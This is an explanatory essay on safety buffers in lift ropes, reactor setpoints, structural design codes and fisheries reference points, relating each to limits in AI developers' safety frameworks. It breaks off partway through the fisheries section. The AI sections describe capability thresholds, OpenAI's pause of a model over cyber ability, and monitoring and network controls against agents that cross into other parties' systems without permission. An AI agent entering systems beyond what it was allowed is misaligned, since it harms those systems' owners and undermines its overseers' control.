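# Safety buffers in engineering, fisheries and aviation, and what they can teach about limits on AI

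## What a safety buffer is and which AI limits it might protect

A safety buffer is a distance people deliberately keep between their operating conditions and the point where they expect serious harm. Bridge designers, fisheries managers, air traffic planners and nuclear regulators all use buffers, usually because nobody knows exactly where the harm begins or how close they are to it. Companies that develop advanced AI have started to write something similar into their safety rules.

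A safety buffer is the distance between a limit and a trigger. The limit is the point beyond which people expect serious harm, whether or not anyone knows exactly where it lies. The trigger is a line the operator reaches first, where a rule requires a response. In a passenger lift, the limit is the load that would break the ropes. The trigger is the much smaller rated load shown on a plate in the car, and the required response is for somebody to step out.

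The distance between the load a lift is allowed to carry and the load that would break its ropes is large. OSHA (2022), the US workplace safety regulator, requires the ropes of a personnel hoist on a building site to have a safety factor of at least 7.95 at a rope speed of 100 feet per minute, rising to 10.70 at 600. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Factors of Safety for Suspension Wire Ropes* calculates the factor for lifts by multiplying the rated breaking strength of one rope by the number of rope runs under load, then dividing by the heaviest static load, which is the weight of the car plus everything it may carry. Suppose a car weighs 1,200 kg and is rated for 800 kg of passengers. At a factor of 10.70, the ropes must hold 21,400 kg, so by this calculation it would take 20,200 kg of passengers to break them, about 25 times the rated load.

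The safety factor calculated for a hoist's ropes can differ from the actual one, because the ropes and the load on them change. OSHA requires employers to inspect personnel hoists at least every three months and to scrap a running rope once it has six scattered broken wires in one lay, the length over which a strand winds once around the rope. The car's position in the shaft can also matter. The European lift standard calculates the factor with the car at the lowest landing, but Elevator World's *On the Safety Factor of Suspension Ropes* argues that the calculation should use the worst position, because a lift can pass at the lowest landing and still fall below the required minimum elsewhere.

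### The general formula

A safety factor is a ratio, and it does not say how likely a failure is. Where people measure a quantity with a known error, they can do better. If the quantity must stay below a limit L, the general form is

trigger = L − kσ

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the error and k is a number that follows from the chance of crossing somebody is prepared to tolerate. Metrologists call the buffer kσ a guard band, and a 2012 guide from a joint committee of OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, and seven other bodies explains how to choose it.

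If the error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the reading is all anyone knows about the quantity, then after a reading m, the chance that the true value lies above L is 1 − Φ((L − m)/σ). Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. At the trigger, m = L − kσ, so the chance is 1 − Φ(k). Setting this to 5% means Φ(k) = 0.95, which gives k = 1.645. Lower readings give a smaller chance, so 5% is the highest chance for any reading the rule allows.

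Suppose a factory may discharge water with at most 10 micrograms of mercury per litre, and its instrument's measurement error has a standard deviation (σ) of 1 microgram per litre. To keep the chance of breaking the limit to 5%, the factory must set its trigger at a reading of 8.355. With no buffer, it could release water that reads 9.99, which has a close to 50% chance of breaking the limit.

| Tolerated chance at the trigger | k if errors are normal | k that suffices for any error distribution |
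|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 |

The last column comes from a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, k = √(1/p − 1), where p is the tolerated chance. It uses only the mean and standard deviation, not the shape of the curve. The two columns differ by a factor of two or three for moderate chances, but by a factor of ten for the rare events that most safety rules address. A buffer for a one-in-a-thousand chance therefore depends heavily on an assumption about extreme errors, which are the hardest to observe.

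Whether the buffer is added to the limit or subtracted from it depends on what people want to avoid. A fish stock must stay above a limit, so its trigger is L + kσ. Sometimes the buffer belongs beyond the limit. OIML gives the example of a police radar with an uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should write tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. This buffer protects drivers from false accusations but doesn't make pedestrians safer.

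### Reasons for keeping a distance

People need a buffer partly because they may measure their current position wrongly. They may also not know where the limit is, and any response takes time to work.

Reactor regulation separates measurement error from delay with unusual care. The US rule on reactor licences, in the eCFR's *Technical specifications*, pairs a "safety limit" on a variable such as pressure with a setting for the automatic device that protects it. The operator must choose the setting so that the device corrects the situation before the plant exceeds the limit. ISA's *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), a recommended practice from a society of instrument engineers, describes two steps for choosing the setting. Engineers first model how the plant behaves in the most severe accident and how long the instruments take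 to react, which gives an "analytical limit". That analysis normally leaves out the inaccuracy of the instruments, so engineers then subtract a second allowance to get the setting.

The second allowance can be hard to estimate even for a well-understood instrument. In *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses a standard that calls for a range wide enough to cover each random error with 95% probability, at 95% confidence. The NRC also recounts a discussion with industry about drift, the slow change in an instrument's readings between calibrations. Suppose a manufacturer specifies a drift of 0.25% of the instrument's range per six months, and the plant recalibrates every 24 months. Adding the drift for the four half-years gives 1%, while combining them as independent random errors, by the square root of the sum of squares, gives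 0.5%. The smaller figure is right only if drift in one half-year is independent of drift in the next. An instrument that drifts steadily in one direction needs the full 1%. The NRC reports that too small an allowance for drift and changing conditions has led to operational problems at plants.

A better gauge does not help when the limit itself is unknown. Earth scientists face this problem with tipping points, levels of warming or pollution beyond which a natural system shifts abruptly and perhaps permanently. The idea of "planetary boundaries" is a response to it. *Tipping points toward sustainability* explains that policymakers should set each boundary conservatively, outside the whole zone of uncertainty around the tipping point. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* offers boundaries at several levels of likelihood instead of a single boundary, partly because the critical value is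 uncertain and partly because it varies from place to place. This leaves governments to choose k openly.

All three reasons fit into one expression. If errors about one's position and errors about the limit are independent, their standard deviations combine as σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²). If the quantity can rise at a rate r and the response takes a time t, the buffer needs a further r × t:

trigger = L − rt − kσ

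If pressure rises at 2 bar per second and a valve takes 3 seconds to open, the delay alone uses up 6 bar of the buffer, however accurate the gauge is. L is now the best estimate of the limit. More data on the limit would reduce σ₂ without changing the other terms.

### Unknown limits and vague limits

The formula applies only to a limit that has a definite value. OIML restricts its method to properties with an "essentially unique true value", and an unknown limit meets that condition because the value exists, though nobody has measured it well. For example, a particular rope will break at some load, but the only sure way to find out which is to break it.

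A vague limit has borderline cases that no further measurement would settle. If the plate in the lift forbade "crowding" instead of giving a maximum weight, two passengers would clearly be allowed and twenty would not, but people who correctly counted seven or eight could still disagree about whether the lift was crowded. Philosophers dispute whether such words have exact but hidden boundaries, which no instrument could find even if they exist.

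Limits on AI can be unknown and can also move. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier policy from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In it, Anthropic wrote that certain abilities might call for stronger safeguards, but that the exact threshold was "not clear at present". Anthropic planned to find the threshold through further assessment, so it was treating the limit as unknown. It added that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example if defenders were using the same abilities, so this limit could also move.

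OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a threshold for biological and chemical weapons that depends on whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this might mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A trial with a thousand novices could establish how many the model helped, but not how many are enough to be meaningful. OpenAI would have to decide on a percentage, and until it did, σ would have nothing to refer to.

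### What a buffer costs, and whom

If a buffer is too small, people come to harm, and if it is too large, they give up something safe and useful, as when the lift makes extra trips, boats stay in port, or the factory treats clean water a second time. OIML uses "consumer's risk" for the chance of accepting an item that breaks the limit and "producer's risk" for the chance of rejecting a sound one. Moving the trigger reduces one risk and increases the other, but better measurement can reduce both.

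The names give a fair idea of who usually pays. Harm tends to fall on passengers, neighbours and people downstream, while the lost benefit falls first on the operator and then, through prices and delays, on its customers. (Fishers are a partial exception, since they lose their living when a stock collapses.)

A little algebra shows how this affects the size of the buffer. Let H be the harm from carrying on when the limit has been passed, B the benefit lost by stopping needlessly, and p the chance that the limit has been passed. Stopping has the smaller expected loss when pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p > B/(B + H). A tolerated chance of 5% is therefore right if the harm is 19 times the lost benefit. Suppose instead that the operator chooses, and that it bears all of B but only a tenth of H. The chance it will tolerate rises to about 34%, k falls from 1.645 to 0.4, and the buffer shrinks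 to a quarter of its width, even though the measurements and arithmetic are correct. This is a good reason for someone other than the operator to choose k, and OIML treats the placing of both lines as a business or policy decision outside the mathematics.

### Two kinds of AI limit

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these thresholds typically take an *if-then* form: *if* a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, *then* the developer adds security measures, monitoring and restrictions on use.

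OpenAI faced such a limit in August 2026. Its framework rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, among other possibilities, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Acting when a level cannot be ruled out is a buffer expressed in words. The police in the radar example act when they are nearly sure that a driver has crossed the limit, whereas OpenAI acted because it was not sure enough that Astra had stayed below it. OpenAI did not say how sure it would have needed to be.

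AI developers' frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and k cannot be derived without a tolerated chance. A risk threshold states directly how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that AI companies set risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable.

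The caution over Astra held back OpenAI's own work. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models, an indefinite hold on its largest planned run of that type, and monitoring that used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the activity it covered. An attack using such a model would have done more harm to other people than these measures did to OpenAI.

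A boundary constraint forbids an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as running code or using websites) from crossing into what belongs to another person, group or system. For example, it might forbid an agent working on a programming task from entering another company's computers without permission. This was a practical concern for OpenAI, which made the same changes partly in response to a security incident involving its own systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

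Distance from this kind of limit is harder to define, since an agent is either inside the other company's server or not. OpenAI's answer is partly to count failures. It designed its network controls so that a single breach does not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet. Delay matters here as well, because an agent can do a great deal in the hour that OpenAI's response could take. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity.

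Whether buffers can protect either kind of limit depends on how people choose a buffer's size, especially when data are poor, and on how buffers are lost in practice without any evidence that less distance is needed. It also depends on whether buffers suit an optimizer, a process that searches many options and selects the one that scores best on a given measure. The formula assumes that errors are accidental and equally likely in either direction. An optimizer searching thousands of options may select those that score well because of measurement error, in which case a σ estimated from ordinary cases is too small.

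## Structural safety factors: from rule of thumb to a target failure probability

For more than a century before they could calculate k, structural engineers guarded against collapse by dividing a beam's breaking strength by a round number taken from experience. In the 1960s researchers began to work out the chance of failure those numbers implied, and code committees then wrote new rules to reproduce that chance.

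### One number for every beam

In 1849 a British Royal Commission asked leading bridge designers how large a safety factor should be. According to *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*, the transcript of an informal talk, one answered three, another answered seven, and the Commission settled on six. Designers then had few formulas for strength and might instead lay a girder across two supports, pile weight on it and see whether it broke.

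Fidler, in *Notes On Building Construction*, tells engineers to find a material's breaking strength from experiments or tables and divide it by the safety factor. The result is the "working stress", the most force per unit of area that the design may put on the material. The breaking strength is the limit here, and the working stress is the trigger. With a safety factor of four, a bar that breaks at 20 tons per square inch may carry 5.

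Fidler's recommended factors run from 3, for a wrought-iron girder under dead load (a steady load such as the structure's own weight), to 10, for a cast-iron pillar exposed to sideways shocks. The authorities did not always agree. For cast-iron girders the Board of Trade accepted anything from 3 to 6, while the engineer Stoney wanted 6. The *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook*, from the early twentieth century, offered a fuller guide:

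| Material | Dead load, as in buildings | Variable load, as in bridges | Machinery | Machinery in hard use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrought iron | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Steel | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Cast iron | 6 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Wood | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Brickwork | 15 | 25 | 30 | 40 |

*Factors Of Safety* gives the same figures as general American practice, with "shock" in place of ordinary machinery. It also reports tests in which a sudden force did about twice the damage of the same force applied slowly. The increase from 5 to 10 for steel therefore mostly reflects a known physical effect, but a single factor combines it with the original 5, which covers everything the engineer doesn't know.

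Andrews (1924) wrote in *The Strength of Steel Frame Buildings* that designers usually adopted a safety factor of four and that many people misunderstood it. A steel frame with a factor of four cannot carry four times its load unharmed. Fidler puts the elastic limit, beyond which metal no longer springs back, at about half the breaking strength, so the frame would start to bend permanently at about twice its load.

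Safety factors then fell. The talk about the Royal Commission compares the commission's factor of six with a modern factor of 1.67, but part of the drop comes from a change of definition. Modern steel codes measure the factor from the yield stress, where permanent stretching begins, rather than from the breaking strength. By Fidler's ratio, a factor of 1.67 against yielding would be about 3.3 against breaking.

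The rest of the fall in safety factors was better justified. A safety factor covers ignorance of materials and theory, and engineers have learned more about both. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, report that better quality control has made construction materials more predictable than they were 30 years earlier. The strength of reinforcing steel now has a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of only 0.03.

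Sometimes the theory that justified a smaller margin was wrong. Brown's *Steel design since 1932* compares successive editions of the British steel code. The highest bending stress the code allowed rose from 8 tons per square inch in 1932 to 10 in 1948. The 1948 edition also let designers use the full stress on longer beams without sideways support. For one section that Brown checked, the maximum length rose from 3.3 metres to about 5.5 metres. Long beams can twist and buckle, and by modern calculations both editions underestimated this, so some beams had too small a margin for decades. The 1969 edition went back to the 1932 curve, and an amendment in 1989 cut the allowance further.

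### Where a single factor fails

*A history of the safety factors* (2011) observes that a designer with a computer can calculate stresses to 0.01% and then add a safety margin of 50% to 100%. The bigger problem is that the same margin protects some structures better than others. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (1980), the National Bureau of Standards study behind modern American load rules for buildings, compares two concrete roofs designed for the same snow and the same allowable stresses, one much heavier than the other. The heavier roof is less likely to fail because most of its load is concrete, whose weight engineers can predict far better than the weight of snow.

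A single safety factor can also be dangerous when two loads oppose each other. In another example from the study, the weight of a tall structure compresses its windward side with 400 pounds per square inch, and the wind pulls on the same side with 500. The net tension is 100 and the material can stand 200, so the safety factor appears to be two. But if the wind load rises by only 20%, to 600, the tension reaches 200, the material's limit. The study mentions this as the suspected cause of the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

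### Separate factors for load and strength

Load and resistance factor design (LRFD) replaces the single divisor with one factor for strength and another for each type of load. Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a 1981 account by one of the method's developers, gives the rule as

φRn ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …

Rn is the nominal strength, which the designer calculates from the code's formula and the specified grade of steel. Each Q is the effect of a nominal load that the code sets. The resistance factor φ, which is less than one, reduces the strength, and the load factors γ, which are usually greater than one, increase the loads.

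In the draft steel code of 1981, φ was 0.85 for beams. The load factor was 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load, which includes people, furniture and anything else that comes and goes. Suppose a beam carries 1,840 pounds of dead load and 960 pounds of live load per foot. The factored load is 1.2 × 1,840 + 1.6 × 960 = 3,744 pounds per foot, and dividing by 0.85 gives a required capacity of 4,405, or 1.57 times the actual total of 2,800. This ratio rises with the share of live load, which engineers find hard to predict. It would be 1.82 if 2,400 of the 2,800 pounds were live load, and 1.48 if 2,400 were dead load.

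The method also detects the cooling-tower problem. Where dead load helps to resist the wind, the code multiplies the dead load by 0.9 and the wind load by 1.3. The tension in the example becomes 1.3 × 500 − 0.9 × 400 = 290 pounds per square inch. The material can withstand only 200, so the design fails the check.

Designers use these factors without seeing the statistics behind them. To derive the factors, researchers treat the strength R and the load Q as random variables, each with a mean and a coefficient of variation V. For continuous steel beams, the ratio of tested to predicted strength had a mean of 1.06 and a V of 0.07. The ratio of actual to specified yield stress had a mean of 1.05 and a V of 0.10, and the ratio of actual to listed dimensions had a mean of 1.00 and a V of 0.05. The product of the means is about 1.11, so the average beam is about 11% stronger than its nominal strength.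 The square root of the sum of the squared coefficients gives the coefficient of variation of the strength, VR = 0.13.

The loads are also described by an average and a V. Dead load averages 5% more than its nominal value, with a V of 0.10. The largest live load in 50 years equals its nominal value on average, with a V of 0.25. Galambos admits "a certain element of judgment" in the strength figures, and the ratio of tested to predicted strength came from only 41 beam tests.

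### The reliability index

The engineer Freudenthal laid the foundations for this approach in the 1950s. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the true safety factor is the ratio of two random quantities, so no single value of it means much and what matters is the probability of failure.

A structural member fails when R is less than Q, which is the same as ln(R/Q) being less than zero. If R and Q are lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), then ln(R/Q) follows a bell curve too. Its mean is roughly ln(Rm/Qm), where Rm is the mean strength and Qm the mean load. Its standard deviation is roughly √(VR² + VQ²), provided that neither V exceeds about 0.30. The reliability index, β (beta), is the number of standard deviations between that mean and zero:

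β = ln(Rm/Qm) / √(VR² + VQ²)

The probability of failure is 1 − Φ(β), so β does the same job as k in the mercury example.

Suppose a member's mean strength is twice its mean load, with VR = 0.13 and VQ = 0.20. The numerator is ln 2 = 0.693 and the denominator is √(0.0169 + 0.04) = 0.239, so β is about 2.9 and the chance of failure is about 0.2%. If the load is less predictable, with VQ = 0.25, the denominator rises to 0.282, β falls to about 2.5, and the chance of failure rises to about 0.7%. The member is then nearly four times as likely to fail, although its average safety factor is still two.

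| VQ | β when Rm/Qm = 2 | Chance of failure | Rm/Qm needed for β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.2 | 0.001% | 1.64 |
| 0.15 | 3.5 | 0.02% | 1.81 |
| 0.20 | 2.9 | 0.2% | 2.05 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.7% | 2.33 |

The index can show waste as well as danger. Galambos designed the same two-span beam under three sets of rules. The older elastic method gave a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot, with a β of 5.6. The newer plastic method and LRFD both gave one weighing 50 pounds per foot, with a β of 3.5.

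Once a committee has fixed β, the statistics also determine how to divide the buffer between load and strength. The division is simplest when both are normally distributed. Suppose the load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the strength has a standard deviation of 15, and the target β is 3.5. The combined standard deviation is √(20² + 15²) = 25, so the mean strength must be 100 + 3.5 × 25 = 187.5.

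If such a member fails, load and strength are most likely to meet at a value engineers call the design point. It is 156, whether calculated from the load (100 + 3.5 × 20²/25) or from the strength (187.5 − 3.5 × 15²/25). Dividing by the means gives a load factor of 156/100 = 1.56 and a resistance factor of 156/187.5 = 0.83. The load accounts for 56 of the 87.5 units of buffer because it is more uncertain than the strength.

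### How engineers chose the target

The target β of 3, which corresponds to a failure chance of about 1 in 740, was based on existing designs rather than on a prior decision about acceptable risk. The National Bureau of Standards study calculated β for steel, concrete, aluminium, masonry and timber members that met the 1979 codes. The values ranged from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to over 7 for certain masonry walls. Many beams and columns fell between 2.5 and 3.0, and engineers generally considered these designs satisfactory. The study therefore adopted targets of 3.0 for dead load combined with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. It then searched for load factors that would come close to these targets across many designs.

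American bridge engineers did the same. In ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), the engineer Dennis Mertz describes how researchers analysed a sample of bridges built to the earlier code and found that their members had an average failure probability of about 2 in 10,000, or a β of 3.5. That average became the target for new bridges.

| Member and load | Target β | Chance of failure if errors are normal |
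|---|---|---|
| Building member, dead load with live load or snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| Building member, wind included | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Building member, earthquake included | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |
| Bolts and welds in steel buildings | about 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Member of a new bridge | 3.5 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Member of an existing bridge, when engineers rate its load | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |

The building figures refer to a life of 50 years, and the bridge code plans for 75.

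Some of these differences have a clear reason. Bolts and welds are cheap and their failure is serious, so designers had always given them more margin. Existing bridges have a lower target largely because of cost. Nowak and Kaszyńska's *Target reliability for new, existing and historical structures* points out that extra strength is much cheaper in a new design than in a finished structure, and that regular inspection reduces the uncertainty. It recommends a β about 1.0 lower for existing structures, but not for historic ones, where damage could be irreparable.

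The low target for wind has a weaker basis. Earlier codes had let designers raise the allowable stress by a third when they included wind, and calibrating to past practice carried that allowance into the lower β, though nobody had fully justified it. The National Bureau of Standards study noted the gap and considered raising the target, but left the matter to the profession because buildings did not seem to be having trouble and their cladding may share some of the load.

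A good record can show that a margin was large enough, but not whether a smaller one would also have been enough. Nowak and Kaszyńska suggest that where a class of structures has had no reported problems, code writers could take the lowest β in that class as the target. In their own calculations for bridge girders in bending under the old code, β ranges from 1.90 to 4.07, so this rule would have given a target near 2 instead of 3.5. Mertz mentions short bridges with a member failure rate of about 6 in 100 that engineers do not consider unsafe. By choosing the average, the committee strengthened the weakest designs without having to decide how safe a bridge should be. Mertz concedes that the level of safety is "still relatively subjective".

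The gain in consistency is easier to defend. Under the new bridge code, Nowak and Kaszyńska's values for the same girders range from 3.68 to 4.32. A short, closely spaced girder now has about the same protection as a long one.

This calibration needs many similar structures that have stood for decades under measured loads. The National Bureau of Standards study warned against applying its load factors even to traffic on bridges or to reactor containments. AI developers have no comparable record, since they replace their models every few months and each new model can do things its predecessors could not. They could use the formula for β, but they would need another basis for the target.

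### Recalibrating with better data

The bridge code's original live-load statistics came from a Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 vehicles, because no other reliable data were available. Nowak and Iatsko repeated the analysis with 34 million vehicles that road sensors had weighed at 37 sites in 18 states. They calculated how much each vehicle would bend spans of 30 to 200 feet, then extrapolated to the worst case in 75 years. They found that bridges designed to the existing code still had a reliability index of about 3.5, but that the code's design load was too light for short spans.

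They nevertheless proposed new factors, because the old load factors were higher than the values at the design point. The live load factor would fall from 1.75 to 1.60, the main dead load factor from 1.25 to 1.20, and φ for steel girders from 1.00 to 0.90. The lower φ raises the required strength by more than the lower load factors reduce it. If dead and live load are each one unit, the required strength rises from 1.25 + 1.75 = 3.00 to (1.20 + 1.60)/0.90 = 3.11. Across their sample, it rose by about 3% to 5%.

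Better materials might have justified a smaller safety margin. Nowak and Iatsko estimate that the average girder can carry 5% to 10% more than the original calibration assumed, but they kept the old strength figures because the new ones needed more analysis.

### Gross errors

The main criticism of these probabilities is that they leave out blunders. The statistics describe ordinary variation in steel, concrete, wind and traffic. They don't cover an engineer who misplaces a decimal point or a contractor who leaves out half the reinforcement, and surveys of real failures find that such errors are the main cause.

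Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, reviewed 216 publications and report that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. Terwel (2014), in *Structural safety*, attributes 80% to 85% to inadequate design and construction processes. Love et al. (2011) attribute 80% to 90% to gross errors, but they take the figure from a 1976 study by Matousek and Schneider. *Human Factors in Civil and Geotechnical Engineering Failures* lists in its references a survey by Matousek at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, which covered 800 construction failures.

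These shares need careful interpretation. Ren and colleagues complain that investigators often stop once they find a "design error" or a "construction error", without asking about the budget or the schedule that led to it. A survey of failures also cannot show how often errors occur. If safety factors prevent nearly all failures from ordinary variation, most of the remaining failures will involve errors, even if errors are rare.

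Some invented numbers show how this can happen. The member with Rm/Qm = 2 and VQ = 0.20 has a calculated 0.18% chance of failure. Suppose one design in a hundred contains an undetected blunder that halves its strength. Those members have a 50% chance of failing, so blunders add 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate and cause about 73% of all failures. The true rate is then nearly four times the calculated one.

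More strength would help less than the formula suggests. If the ratio of strength to load rises from 2 to 2.5, failures from ordinary variation fall by a factor of 30, but failures from blunders fall by a factor of less than three. An independent check that caught two-thirds of blunders would reduce those failures by about as much without any extra steel. Ren and colleagues quote the engineer Allen's view that safety factors are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". That is an overstatement for moderate errors like these, but fair for an error that leaves a structure with a tenth of its intended strength.

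A calculation can also omit a whole type of failure. A safety factor on bending strength, for example, offers little protection against brittle fracture in cold steel. Brown recounts that the Liberty ships, built of steel during the Second World War, suffered from low temperatures and concentrated stress, and that there were around 1,500 significant brittle fractures. The British building code first mentioned brittle fracture in 1959 and first required tests for it in 1966.

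Supporters of the method accept much of this. Galambos calls the calculated reliability "notional" and says it is for comparing designs, while other controls must guard against human error. On this view, engineers use the figure of 2 in 10,000 to spread material sensibly among the members of a bridge, and nobody should expect it to match a count of collapsed bridges. The defence is reasonable, because the absolute numbers, like those for k, depend on the tails of the distributions.

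Defenders also argue that a whole structure is usually safer than any one of its members. Mertz explains that when a girder in a multi-girder bridge starts to give way, the deck can pass its load to the neighbouring girders, so the chance that the bridge collapses is lower than 2 in 10,000. This works only if the girder yields gradually and its neighbours have strength to spare. If a structure collapses when any one of its 100 members fails, and the members fail independently, a 2 in 10,000 chance of failure for each member gives the structure about a 2% chance of collapse. Nowak and Kaszyńska therefore recommend a β of 4.0 for main members with no alternative path for the load, compared with 3.5 where one exists.

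Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both. Probabilities help them set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors remain indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, notes that practising engineers also rely on quality assurance and on robustness design, which aims to keep the loss of one member from bringing down the rest of the structure.

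## Fisheries reference points: a limit, a precautionary line and a rule for cutting catches

Fisheries scientists learn where a fish stock's limit lies mainly after people have fished the stock past it, because they cannot test a stock to failure as bridge engineers did with samples. The limit can also move as the sea changes. They therefore estimate it from past data, set a precautionary line above it and cut catches by formula when the stock falls below a trigger level.

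### Why stocks collapse

A fish stock is a population that managers treat as a unit, such as North Sea cod. Each year fishing and natural causes remove some adults, and young fish grow up to replace them. Scientists call the number of young that survive to join the stock "recruitment". A large cod lays millions of eggs, so when adults are plentiful, recruitment depends more on food, temperature and predators than on the number of parents. But if the number of adults drops too low, recruitment falls too.

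Suppose young fish replace 30,000 tonnes of adults a year as long as the stock has at least 100,000 tonnes of spawning adults, and proportionally less below that. If fishing and natural deaths together remove 30,000 tonnes a year, a stock of 100,000 tonnes holds steady. If one bad year cuts it to 90,000, the young replace only 27,000 tonnes and the stock falls to 87,000, then to 83,100. The shortfall from 100,000 grows by 30% a year, and the last adults disappear in the ninth year. If fishing and natural deaths had instead removed 30% of the stock each year, they would have taken only the 27,000 tonnes that the young replaced, and the stock would have stayed at 90,000.

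Some stocks may do worse than this because of the Allee effect, in which a population's growth per adult weakens once the population becomes too small. The effect could explain why some stocks have not recovered after overfishing stopped. In *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)*, Lordan, Orio and colleagues (2022) report evidence of it in four of nine herring stocks in the Northeast Atlantic. For cod off southern Newfoundland, they put the threshold for the effect at very roughly 20–25% of the unfished stock.

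The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which covers fish that migrate or straddle national waters and the high seas, directed governments to manage such risks with reference points. *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)* (Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues, 2022) traces the wording that most fisheries authorities now use to this agreement. Limit reference points keep fishing within safe biological limits, while target reference points must not be exceeded on average. Managers can therefore overshoot a target in some years, but the risk of crossing a limit should be very low, although the agreement does not give a number.

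The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) chose 5%. ICES is an intergovernmental body whose scientists advise governments around the Northeast Atlantic. Its *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) combines the 5% figure with the aim of maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the highest average catch a stock can supply over the long term.

### Blim and Bpa

ICES calls its limit Blim and defines it as the stock size below which there is a high risk of reduced recruitment. Stock size here means spawning-stock biomass, the total weight of mature fish. To find Blim, scientists plot the spawning biomass of each past year against the number of young it produced. If the points allow, they fit a "hockey stick", a line that rises from zero and then turns flat:

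recruitment = a × (spawning biomass or Blim, whichever is smaller)

The slope a is the number of recruits per tonne of spawners, and Blim is the biomass at the bend.

ICES adds a buffer to Blim to allow for errors in its estimates of stock size. The precautionary reference point, Bpa, is

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

This is the general formula for a buffer on a logarithmic scale, since ln Bpa = ln Blim + 1.645σ. Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the latest biomass estimate, and 1.645, as in the mercury example, gives a 5% chance that the true biomass is below Blim when the estimate equals Bpa. Fisheries scientists use logarithms because their errors tend to be proportional to the size of the stock. Estimates for large and small stocks are more likely to all be out by 20% than to all be out by 20,000 tonnes.

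For a stock with a Blim of 100,000 tonnes, Bpa is about 139,000 tonnes if σ is 0.2 and about 193,000 tonnes if σ is 0.4. Doubling the uncertainty therefore increases the buffer from 39,000 tonnes to 93,000. For blue whiting, ICES (2022) used a Blim of 1.5 million tonnes and a σ of 0.246, giving a Bpa of 2.25 million. Where a model produces no σ, or one that looks unrealistically low, ICES scientists often multiply Blim by 1.4, which is close to assuming that σ is 0.2.

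This σ leaves out any error in Blim itself. Albertsen and colleagues summarise a study of 51 stocks of small open-water fish, in which estimates of Blim were considerably uncertain and depended on the method, the length of the data series and whether the stock was growing or shrinking. If the error in Blim had a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same logarithmic scale, including it would raise σ from 0.2 to 0.36 and Bpa in the example from 139,000 to 181,000 tonnes.

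The value of σ also doesn't cover the possibility that the whole model is wrong. PelAC's *Fishing Opportunities 2026* (2025), from a council of fishing-industry and other interest groups that advises the EU, describes such a case for western horse mackerel. The old model put the stock below Blim, and ICES advised a catch of zero. In 2024 scientists adopted a new model, which put the stock at about its trigger. The estimate rose because the model changed, not because the stock had grown. A buffer based on the error within one model could not have covered a change of that size.

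### From stock size to fishing rate

Managers can influence the size of a stock only through fishing, so ICES translates its biomass limit into fishing rates. Fishing mortality, F, is the rate at which fishing removes fish. An F of 0.3 would remove about 26% of the fish in a year if nothing else killed them. Flim is the rate that would eventually bring the average stock down to Blim. The precautionary rate, Fpa, is the highest rate that keeps the long-term chance of the stock being below Blim at or below 5%.

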